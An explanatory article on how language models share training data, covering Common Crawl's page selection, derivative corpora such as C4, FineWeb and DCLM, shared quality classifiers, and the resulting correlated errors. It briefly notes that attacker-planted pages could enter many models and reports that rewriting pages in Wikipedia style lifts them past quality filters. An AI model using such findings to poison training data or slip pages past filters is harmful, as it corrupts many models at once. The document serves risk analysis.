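# Shared training data as a common point of failure across language models

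## What does it mean for language models to depend on the same data?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. That ability lets it answer questions, write prose and produce code. Many competing companies and institutes build such models, but they take much of their training text from the same sources: Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), public code, and a small set of ready-made collections of questions and answers. People who use several models together, for instance to have one check another's work, usually assume that the models won't make the same mistake. That assumption may be wrong if the models learned from the same text, because a false statement, an insecure coding habit or a page planted by an attacker could pass from one source into many models.

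### How developers train a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words stored as numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model. When it predicts wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect. The result is a base model, and the text used to train it is the pretraining corpus. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, using much smaller datasets. Some contain sample requests with good answers for the model to imitate, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Others are used for reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for good outputs. These rewards can come from a preference dataset, which records which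 of two or more answers a person or a model judged better.

A model's training data consists of several collections of very different sizes, and two models can share one but not the others. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the proportions because its developers publish the training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining the 7-billion-weight version, or about 24 terabytes at four bytes per token. An intermediate stage called mid-training used another 150 billion tokens. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 100 billion of these came from a new pool of higher-quality text. Post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

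### Sharing data, sharing weights, sharing a provider

Two models share data when their developers trained them separately on overlapping text. The models end up with different weights because the rest of the data, the order of the training text and the model design usually differ.

Two models share weights when both start from the same base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, follows three lines of post-training from the same Olmo 3 base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. All three start with whatever errors the base model learned. Models that share a base belong to one model family, though people also use "family" for models of different sizes that a developer trained separately and sells under one name.

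Two products share a provider when both send their requests to the same company's system. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel et al., 2022) gives the example of software that screens job applications. One vendor, HireVue, had 700 companies as customers, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. If many employers use one vendor's system unmodified, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects loses a chance at all of them. An outage at the vendor would also affect every customer, regardless of what data the system was trained on.

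In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so one model's weights produce another model's training data. Two students of the same teacher have separate weights, but both can learn mistakes from the teacher's answers.

Two language models can depend on the same data because they share weights, which were trained on that data, or because they were trained on it separately. Outsiders often cannot tell which is the case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. Two Llama models from Meta, a text-only model and an image-and-text model apparently built on it, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both missed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew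 of no publicly stated link between them.

### Common-mode dependency

Engineers protect critical systems with spares, and a spare helps only if whatever disables the first component leaves the second one working. A 1975 study of American nuclear reactors used the term "common-mode failure" for cases where that condition does not hold, defining them as "multiple failures which are dependent, thereby causing the joint failure probability to increase". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now mostly uses the term "common-cause failure". Its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) breaks such a failure into a shared cause, such as a bad maintenance procedure, and a coupling factor, the route by which the cause reaches several components, such as one crew servicing them all.

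A common-mode dependency is a component that several systems rely on, so one fault in it can make them fail together. For language models, that component is a dataset. A false claim in the dataset would be the shared cause, and the coupling factor would be that several developers trained on the dataset.

Two points in the NRC's treatment of common-cause failures apply well to language models. First, if the same poor procedure leaves one valve with a wrongly set switch and another with badly installed packing, the NRC counts this as a common-cause failure. Similarly, one bad source could lead two models to different wrong answers, and a count of identical mistakes would not capture this shared cause. Second, when one component fails and its twin then passes a test, the NRC does not take the pass as proof that the twin was safe from the same cause.

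### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers hoped to get the benefits of redundancy from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. This can make the system very reliable if their failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions fail independently and published the result in 1986.

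In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write separate programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote 18. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, but could consult any reference book. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between versions so that the screening would not filter out common faults. The experimenters then ran all 27 versions on the same one million inputs and checked the outputs against those of a separate, heavily tested program.

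Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that about 127 inputs would have caused shared failures if the versions had failed independently. The difference is far too large to be chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that these programs failed independently.

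Knight and Leveson's experiment could not settle why different programmers made the same mistakes. The common faults they had examined at that point all involved versions from both universities, which counts against similar teaching at one university as the explanation. Some faults came from the same gap in understanding. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Knight and Leveson also suggested that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

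Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no test of independence in the rival experiment their critics cited, and that a NASA-led study of 20 further programs had confirmed their result. They also denied having concluded that the method was useless, and their figures support this. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed on 0.004%. The individual failure rates imply that if the versions had failed independently, the group rate would have been lower still, at roughly 0.0001%.

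Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students. They used 23 models, three programming languages and the original specification. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. On one million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. The most common fault was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle passing through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues list shared training text, the shared specification and related models as possible explanations for the coincident failures, but their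 design does not separate the effects of each.

### The arithmetic of dependence

Suppose two models each answer a fraction p of a set of questions wrongly. Score every answer as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and let r be the correlation between the two columns of scores. It is 0 when one model's errors carry no information about the other's, and 1 when both fail on exactly the same questions. Each column has variance p(1−p), and the covariance of the two is the probability that both are wrong minus p². Since correlation is covariance divided by variance, the probability of joint failure is

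p² + r·p(1−p).

If two models each have an error rate of p = 0.1 and their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The proportional effect of dependence grows as models improve. At p = 0.01, the same correlation raises joint failure from 0.01% to about 0.5%, a factor of 50. Bommasani and colleagues measure dependence with this kind of ratio, dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected under independence.

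The formula assumes that the two models have the same error rate and that p and r are measured on the same questions. Under those assumptions it is exact, because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. It does not extend to three or more models, because correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail together. It counts every question that both models get wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

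A second formula covers larger groups. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. Take n estimates of the same quantity, all with the same variance and with the same correlation r between every pair. The average of the n estimates then has the same variance as the average of

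n / (1 + (n−1)r)

independent estimates. At r = 0.5, three estimates are worth 1.5 and ten are worth about 1.8. However many one adds, the total never exceeds 1/r, here 2. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models that judged short texts. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges.

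This formula needs stronger assumptions than the one for joint failure. If the estimates differ in variance, the result is no longer a true ratio of variances, and an average correlation can hide a cluster of near-copies. The formula also describes only scatter. If every model is biased in the same direction on every question, averaging does not reduce that bias. A group also has no single correct effective number. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports about 2 for a panel of 32 models when answers are scored as right or wrong, and between 4 and 6.5 when the measure is the variety in the models' departures from human opinion.

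### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who worry about shared training data are usually making three claims: that models share data, that they share errors, and that the shared data causes the shared errors. Each claim needs its own evidence. Training records or a direct comparison of datasets can show that two models share data. Asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers can show whether they share errors, even if nothing is known about their training. Neither kind of evidence is enough to show that the shared data causes the shared errors, because that depends on what would have happened if the models had been trained on different data.

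Models can make correlated errors without sharing any data. For example, two models might answer 1,000 questions. Both always get 800 easy ones right, and each gets the other 200 wrong half the time, independently of the other model. Each has an error rate of 10%, and both are wrong on about 50 questions, or 5%. The correlation between their errors is 0.44, close to the 0.5 in the earlier example, and it arises only because some questions are harder than others. This illustrates Knight and Leveson's point about hard problems. Wrong answer keys, similar model designs and a common teacher model could also raise the correlation.

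Shared training data plausibly causes models to fail in the same ways, but not in every case, because one model may have seen enough correct text elsewhere to outweigh a bad source. *The Universe of Universes* (2026), a paper on combining several models, therefore goes too far in stating that two models with common training data "necessarily exhibit correlated failure modes" wherever that data is wrong or biased. Bommasani and colleagues tested a "component-sharing hypothesis", which holds that systems built from the same parts will more often fail the same people. They tested shared training data separately from a shared base model. Sharing data reliably had the predicted effect in their experiments, which used prediction tasks much simpler than a modern language model's. Sharing a base model had this effect only sometimes, depending on how they adapted the model to each task.

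## Which web text do language models have in common?

Much of the web text that language models have in common comes from Common Crawl, a small American non-profit. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded it in 2007 to give people outside the big search companies access to web data. By its own count, its archive holds over 300 billion pages, and anyone can download them for free. It adds a new snapshot roughly every month.

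Developers rarely train on a raw snapshot, because it contains a lot of spam, repeated text and menus. Someone first has to extract the readable text, filter it and remove duplicates, which produces a derivative corpus. Two developers can therefore have the same web text because they downloaded the same derivative corpus or because they built separate ones from the same snapshots.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

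In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack describes how Common Crawl chooses pages, based on interviews with its director and main crawl engineer in 2023. Common Crawl's database then held 25 billion known web addresses. It fetches only two to three billion pages a month, so it has to rank the addresses.

Since 2017 it has ranked them mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a web domain by following links from other domains. For a domain x, the score is

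H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x),

where the sum runs over all other domains y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain with direct links from 10 others, and two-step links from another 100, scores 10 + 100/2 = 60. Unlike in Google's PageRank, a link from an important domain counts for no more than a link from an obscure one.

Common Crawl gives every page the score of its domain. It then raises the priority of addresses that are new or that it has not visited for a while, and fetches pages in order of priority until it fills the monthly quota. Domains with high scores are more likely to appear in a snapshot, and it fetches more of their pages. Even so, a snapshot contains only some of Wikipedia's articles.

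Common Crawl chooses pages without considering whether they are accurate or well written. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared Common Crawl's choices with the scores of quality classifiers, the small models that many developers use to decide which pages to keep. Across 5.65 million hosts (roughly, individual sites), the share of a site's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched was almost unrelated to the share of fetched pages that passed a quality filter (rank correlation −0.08). In a simulated crawl of 10% of the pages, choosing sites by centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing at random, depending on the classifier. Choosing with perfect knowledge of each site would have found 4 to 8 times as many.

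Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, estimates that each snapshot he examined missed tens of millions of high-scoring pages whose addresses Common Crawl already knew. He assumes that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. A corpus built only from Common Crawl's archive cannot include pages that the crawler never fetched.

### How much one snapshot repeats another

Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts (*October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). About 830 million of the addresses were new to the archive, so Common Crawl had visited roughly 62% of them before. The September figure was about 73%, based on the totals in *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). These percentages are upper limits on repeated text, because a page may have changed between visits.

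Common Crawl snapshots taken years apart also share domains. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) modelled which domains recurred in snapshots from 2020 to 2025. A model in which every domain had the same chance of dropping out or being missed did not fit the data. Adding a persistent core of domains that appear in every crawl, and a shell of domains that come and go, improved the fit. On this model, two snapshots overlap less the further apart they are in time, but the overlap never reaches zero. Two developers who chose snapshots from different years would therefore both have text from the core domains, though not necessarily from the same pages.

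### From archived page to training text

Common Crawl publishes each snapshot in several formats. WARC files hold what the web server sent back, mainly the page's HTML code. WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from that code, and WAT files hold metadata. In October 2026 the compressed WARC files took up 86.19 tebibytes and the WET files 5.85, about 7% as much.

WET files take less computation to process, but they include a lot of menus and other boilerplate. Many corpus builders therefore go back to the WARC files and run their own extractor, usually one of three free programs: jusText, trafilatura or resiliparse. The choice affects what a model can learn from a page. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found that scores differed between extractors by up to 10 percentage points on a test of questions about tables and up to 3 points on a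 coding test. If an extractor garbles tables, the garbled versions can end up in the training data of every model that uses the resulting corpus.

Common Crawl cut files off at 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 mebibytes since then. Corpora that draw on older snapshots all have the same truncated pages, whichever extractor their developers picked.

### The main derivative corpora

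The table lists the best-known corpora in rough order of release. Their sizes are not directly comparable because the builders filtered and deduplicated to different degrees and counted tokens differently.

| Corpus and builder | Snapshots | Text extraction | Size in tokens | Some models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (Google) | April 2019 only | WET files | about 156 billion | T5; part of the first Llama's data |
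| RedPajama-V1 (Together and partners) | Five, from 2019 to 2023 | WET files, through CCNet | 1.2 trillion, including other sources | RedPajama-INCITE, OpenLLaMA |
| RefinedWeb (Technology Innovation Institute) | All up to early 2023 | trafilatura | 5 trillion, of which 600 billion are public | Falcon |
| Dolma (Allen Institute for AI) | 2020 to 2023 | WET files, through CCNet | 3 trillion, including other sources | The first OLMo |
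| FineWeb (Hugging Face) | 96 at first, from 2013 to 2024 | trafilatura | 15 trillion | SmolLM, through the FineWeb-Edu subset |
| DCLM-Pool (academic and industry group) | All before 2023 | resiliparse | 240 trillion | DCLM-7B and OLMo 2, through a filtered subset |
| Nemotron-CC (NVIDIA) | 99, from 2013 to 2024 | jusText | 6.3 trillion | Nemotron-H |
| Atlantic-CC (December 2026) | A fixed pool of Common Crawl data | Small models that imitate a language model | 17.1 trillion | Research models of up to 2.9 billion weights, using the same method |

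CCNet, which appears twice in the table, is a processing pipeline that Facebook released in 2019. It removes repeated paragraphs, identifies each page's language and sorts pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. For the first Llama model, Meta ran it on five snapshots from 2017 to 2020. Meta also added C4, so it trained Llama on two differently filtered versions of the same archive. RedPajama-V1 was an attempt to reproduce Llama's data in public. RedPajama-V2, a later and much larger release, covers 84 snapshots. *DataOrchestra* (2026) reports that each group of documents in it is labeled with its snapshot and that the documents fall into three quality levels. Users can decide how much to discard.

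Most of these corpora come directly from Common Crawl rather than from one another, and they often use the same snapshots. RefinedWeb and DCLM-Pool, for example, both use nearly everything that Common Crawl collected up to the end of 2022. DCLM-Pool, which is meant for experiments in filtering, is much closer to raw text than the others. Developers train on a subset of it that has about 4 trillion tokens.

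The two newest corpora in the table were built from the same pages in different ways. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, 2025) reports four times as many unique tokens of real web text as the DCLM training set. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, the corpus also contains 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, which a language model wrote, largely by rephrasing web pages. As in distillation, that model's errors could enter the corpus.

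Two developers could start with the same web snapshots and train on quite different text, because the amount of text they get depends on how they curate the pages. To build Atlantic-CC, *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) used a language model that was given a written description of useful training data and either turned each page's HTML into clean text or rejected the page. From the same pages, this model produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as the DCLM method and 1.3 times as many as the Nemotron-CC method. Running it on the whole web would cost too much, so a series of much smaller models was trained to copy its decisions, and they matched 94.6% of its choices to keep or reject a page.

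Researchers can sometimes follow a single page through this process. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025. One of them also appeared in FineWeb, which by then covered snapshots up to June 2025, and its timestamp matched Common Crawl's capture to the second.

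### Which models use the archive

The evidence is strongest for open models, because Olmo's developers publish their training data and others at least name their corpora. For *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a small model for classifying and searching text, 79% of the first-stage training tokens came from FineWeb-Edu. ELMOD, a German and English model for mobile phones, was trained on English text from DCLM and German text from raw Common Crawl snapshots (*From Data to Device*, 2026).

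Larger open projects often combine many corpora, but this adds less variety than one might expect. The Marin project's latest large training run began with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Held (2026) notes in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that most of the data came from four organisations: the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European language-technology project. Many of the datasets largely duplicated one another because they came from the same sources, including Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, which runs its own crawls.

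Developers reuse the Common Crawl archive to save money and to make their models comparable with others. BigScience, a research collaboration that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, included filtered Common Crawl text partly because leaving it out would have made comparisons with earlier models unreliable. Baack argues that this kind of reasoning has made a few filtered versions of the archive into defaults.

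For closed models, the detailed evidence is old. OpenAI disclosed the composition of GPT-3's training data in 2020. Baack puts Common Crawl's share at more than 80%, while Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, says about 60%. Both are right, because filtered Common Crawl supplied 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens in the dataset (82%), but OpenAI sampled it less heavily than the other sources, so it made up 60% of the tokens used in training.

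OpenAI stopped publishing such figures with GPT-4, and Meta with Llama 2. More recent documents give only broad categories. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists publicly available internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists public web data, non-public data from third parties, data from contractors and consenting users, and synthetic data. Neither card names Common Crawl, though Anthropic's describes the company's own web crawler.

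Baack reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers. Hall has the impression that the largest developers have "seemingly moved on" to these, while open models still get most of their pretraining data from Common Crawl's public archive. That is plausible, but running a crawler does not prove that a company has stopped using Common Crawl. Paris and colleagues state that the web text in GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM is based on Common Crawl. Published records support this for GPT-3, the first Llama and Falcon, but not for every later model with the same name.

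Developers of closed models could also train on the same web text without using Common Crawl, since their own crawlers can visit the same public pages. How much of their web text overlaps is unknown.

### What the archive leaves out

Common Crawl's staff say they don't have a copy of the whole web. Their crawler collects HTML and only rarely PDFs or images. It also misses anything a site publishes and removes between two visits.

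English dominates the archive. Baack attributes this partly to the crawler running from the United States, since multilingual sites tend to show American visitors the English version. Many corpus builders then discard text in other languages. The most widely used version of C4 and Nemotron-CC are both English only.

Regional gaps are harder to measure, because nobody knows how large the web is or how it divides by country. Links give some indication of them, because a community whose sites attract few links from elsewhere will score low on harmonic centrality, however much its members write. Compared with random order, ordering sites by centrality in Ostendorff's simulation roughly halved the number of top-level domains in the crawl (address endings such as .de for Germany or .ke for Kenya). The real loss may be smaller, because the simulation used centrality alone, whereas Common Crawl also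 prioritises pages it has not visited recently.

Some large sites are missing from Common Crawl because their owners block it. Facebook has done so for many years, and the New York Times began more recently, to keep AI companies from training on its articles. Site owners block crawlers through robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages crawlers may visit. Common Crawl follows these rules voluntarily.

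### Sites that withdraw consent

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, measured how quickly such refusals were spreading. Its study *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt rules put about 5% of all the tokens in C4 off limits. Among the most actively maintained and important sources, the figure was 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

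These percentages describe what a crawler could no longer collect if it obeyed the rules. C4 itself has not shrunk, because its text dates from April 2019 and people who downloaded it still have it. New restrictions mostly affect later snapshots, and the difference between the 5% and 28% figures suggests that those snapshots will lose good sources faster than they lose text overall.

In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade association of American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter. Southern (2026) reports the demands in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*. The association wanted Common Crawl to stop collecting content from the association's members and also to remove protected material from its existing datasets. The second demand conflicts with what Common Crawl's director argued in the 2023 interviews, that any removal should happen where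 people use the data and not where Common Crawl collects it.

When a site blocks Common Crawl, its new pages are missing from every corpus that depends on later snapshots, whatever filter the builder uses. Models trained on those corpora would have the same gap in their knowledge, unless their developers found the text elsewhere. Deleting pages from old snapshots would affect only corpora built afterwards. Existing copies of C4 or FineWeb would keep the pages until someone removed them there as well.

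A robots.txt file can set different rules for different crawlers, so a publisher may block Common Crawl while allowing a search engine or a company that pays for a licence. Developers with licences would keep access to text that users of Common Crawl's free archive had lost. Restrictions could make the web text used to train open models more alike, but less like the text used to train some closed models.

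## Who decides which web pages are good enough to train on?

Developers throw away most of the web text they start with. The DCLM corpus, for example, contains only the top-scoring 10% of the pages that survived basic cleaning. What a model learns from the web therefore depends partly on the filter that picks the pages.

A shared filter can be a common point of failure even when two models are trained on different pages. Suppose two developers use snapshots from different years, with no page in common, but apply the same filter. If that filter wrongly discards text in dialect, both models are likely to handle dialect badly.

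### Rules and perplexity

The simplest filters are fixed rules. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes the ones Google used for C4. Google discarded every page with fewer than three sentences, deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, and discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words, whatever the page was about. The punctuation rule deletes headings and list items even when they are useful.

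A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure how predictable a page is. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of a page's N tokens, based on the tokens before it, the page's perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

CCNet measures how closely a page resembles Wikipedia by computing the page's perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia text. The model predicts each token from the four before it. If it gave every token on a page a probability of 1/20, the page's perplexity would be 20. A lower perplexity means a closer resemblance.

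Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at what such filters throw out in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*. Their version of the perplexity filter is trained on the corpus itself and discards pages whose perplexity is unusually high or low. They compared it with two measures that need less compute. Both use how common each of a page's tokens is in the whole corpus, one taking the average across the page and the other the spread. In 600,000 documents from Dolma, the pages with an extreme average were mostly blank lines at one end, and foreign-language text or special characters at the other. Many pages with an extreme spread were lists of nouns without sentences. Pages with extreme perplexity often looked like normal prose but made no sense.

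Removing most of that text does no harm, but removing the foreign-language text might. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese Wikipedia text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter based on average token frequency treated nearly all of it as noise, but the filter began to accept the Chinese text when they added much more. The filter could therefore reject an article in one corpus and accept the same article in another.

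Different filters can also give conflicting results on the same English text. While building Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a typical set of rules and a perplexity filter on 13 Common Crawl snapshots. Together, these removed 18% of the text that a trained classifier had rated as high quality, so the team stopped applying them to high-scoring pages.

### How a trained classifier scores a page

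To build a trained classifier, a developer collects examples of good text and ordinary text, and trains a small model to tell them apart. The model then scores every page. Many developers use fastText, a free program from Facebook, because it needs little computing power. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens with fastText takes 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors. A classifier built on a neural language model needs about 6,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips for the same task.

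FastText gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers. Single words carry no information about word order, so fastText also gives vectors to n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words. The version in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), the paper that introduced fastText, saves memory by assigning word pairs to 10 million slots, and all pairs in a slot share one vector.

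To score a page, fastText averages the vectors of all its words and n-grams. A linear layer then multiplies each number in the average by a weight and sums the results to get z. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a score between 0 and 1. During training, fastText adjusts the vectors and weights so that positives score close to 1 and negatives close to 0.

Real classifiers often use vectors with hundreds of numbers, but *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that two are enough to separate two classes. Here are two three-word pages with invented vectors:

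| Page 1 | Vector | Page 2 | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| why | (3, 0) | cheap | (−1, 3) |
| ice | (1, 1) | ice | (1, 1) |
| floats | (1, 0) | delivery | (0, 2) |
| why ice | (2, 0) | cheap ice | (−1, 2) |
| ice floats | (3, −1) | ice delivery | (1, 2) |
| **Average** | (2, 0) | **Average** | (0, 2) |

If the weights are 1 and −1, z is 2 for the first page and −2 for the second, and the scores are 0.88 and 0.12. The word "ice" adds nothing to either total. The developer then ranks all pages by score and keeps a fixed share, such as the top 10%, in which case the first page is kept only if at least 90% of pages score lower.

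This calculation does not check whether a page is true. If "sinks" and "ice sinks" had the same vectors as "floats" and "ice floats", the page "why ice sinks" would also score 0.88.

### The DCLM classifier

DCLM is a project for comparing ways to build training data. Its organisers fix the model design and training recipe, so differences in results come from the data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used this set-up to test several filters by training 1.4-billion-weight models on the pages each one kept. They scored each model on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect. Rules alone gave 27.5. Ranking pages by PageRank gave 26.1, asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6, and filtering by perplexity gave 29.0. A fastText classifier did best, with 30.2.

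That classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples. Some of these came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, and the rest were popular posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were a random sample of RefinedWeb, which is web text after rule-based cleaning.

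The choice of positive examples made a big difference. With a larger model, the two sources together scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia and 37.5 for a mix resembling the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 38.7.

Li and colleagues used benchmark results, rather than a theory of what makes a good web page, to decide which pages were good enough. They found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for picking training data.

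The gains from filtering are large. After training on 2.6 trillion tokens, DCLM's 7-billion-weight model answered 64% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. The main argument for filters like this is that they let developers with small budgets build much better models than they otherwise could.

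*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) shows that a page's rank in such a filter depends as much on how rare that kind of page is on the web as on how common it is among the positives. A perfect classifier would rank pages by the ratio of the two frequencies. Suppose one kind of page makes up 10% of the positives and 5% of the web, and another makes up 2% of the positives and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 20, so the classifier would rank the second kind higher even though it is rarer among the positives.

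Their experiments fit this account. As they made the filter stricter, small models generally got better at school science questions. But a very strict filter made the models worse at predicting the positives, except when the positives were the science questions. Classifiers trained on different positives also tended to select text closer to common benchmarks. Developers who build separate filters may therefore still push their training data in a similar direction.

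### The FineWeb-Edu classifier

According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu by having Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 random web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Hugging Face then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings and ran it on all of FineWeb. Keeping pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Meta and Microsoft had used the same technique for the unpublished training data of Llama 3 and Phi-3.

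Llama 3's rating of a page can therefore affect models that have no other connection to Meta. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked students to rate 100 pages with the same instructions. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than those from a newer version of Llama 3. The gap may be smaller for typical pages, because the researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores were easy to change.

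They had found those pages by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. The average scores from two NVIDIA classifiers rose more, from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages passed the usual threshold only after being rewritten. Some of them may have deserved to pass, since a rewrite can make a messy page easier to learn from. But the result suggests that style affects the scores separately from content, and that someone could get a page to pass by rewriting it.

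### How the classifiers spread

Other developers reuse these classifiers. To make GneissWeb, Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM cut FineWeb to about 10 trillion tokens with a set of filters that included the unmodified DCLM classifier and a second fastText classifier that they trained themselves. A language model had written most of the positive training examples for the second classifier.

Hugging Face reused the classifiers' output to train a small model on web text that was 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, *SmolLM2*, 2025).

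NVIDIA combined the two approaches in Nemotron-CC. It used the DCLM classifier but avoided FineWeb-Edu's because of the licence on Llama 3's ratings. Instead, it had two other models rate the same 460,000 pages and trained a classifier on each set of ratings. Each page then received the highest of its three ranks. Using the highest rank keeps good pages that one classifier misses, but it also lets in pages that only one overrates.

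NVIDIA used the same three classifiers for a newer model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the classifiers gave high scores to some uninformative translated pages, such as advertisements and everyday chat, and that the team noticed only after training had begun. Anyone else who applied these classifiers to translated text could have the same problem.

Developers can also train a new classifier on the old examples. For Ultra-FineWeb, Wang and colleagues trained their own fastText model, but its positive examples included OpenHermes 2.5, posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive and pages that Llama 3 had rated highly for FineWeb-Edu. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small Chinese models, also lists the first two among its positive examples.

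Even with this reuse, developers can end up with different pages. In one snapshot, Su found 11.4 million documents that the DCLM classifier, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, or both rated high quality. Only 10% of them got that rating from both. A model trained on one classifier's selection could therefore miss most of the other's, even if both selections came from the same snapshot.

### What the filters favour

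To choose the proportions for SmolLM2, Ben Allal and colleagues trained identical models on 350 billion tokens from each corpus and from mixtures of the two. The table shows the models' scores in percent.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
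| HellaSwag (picking how a text continues) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

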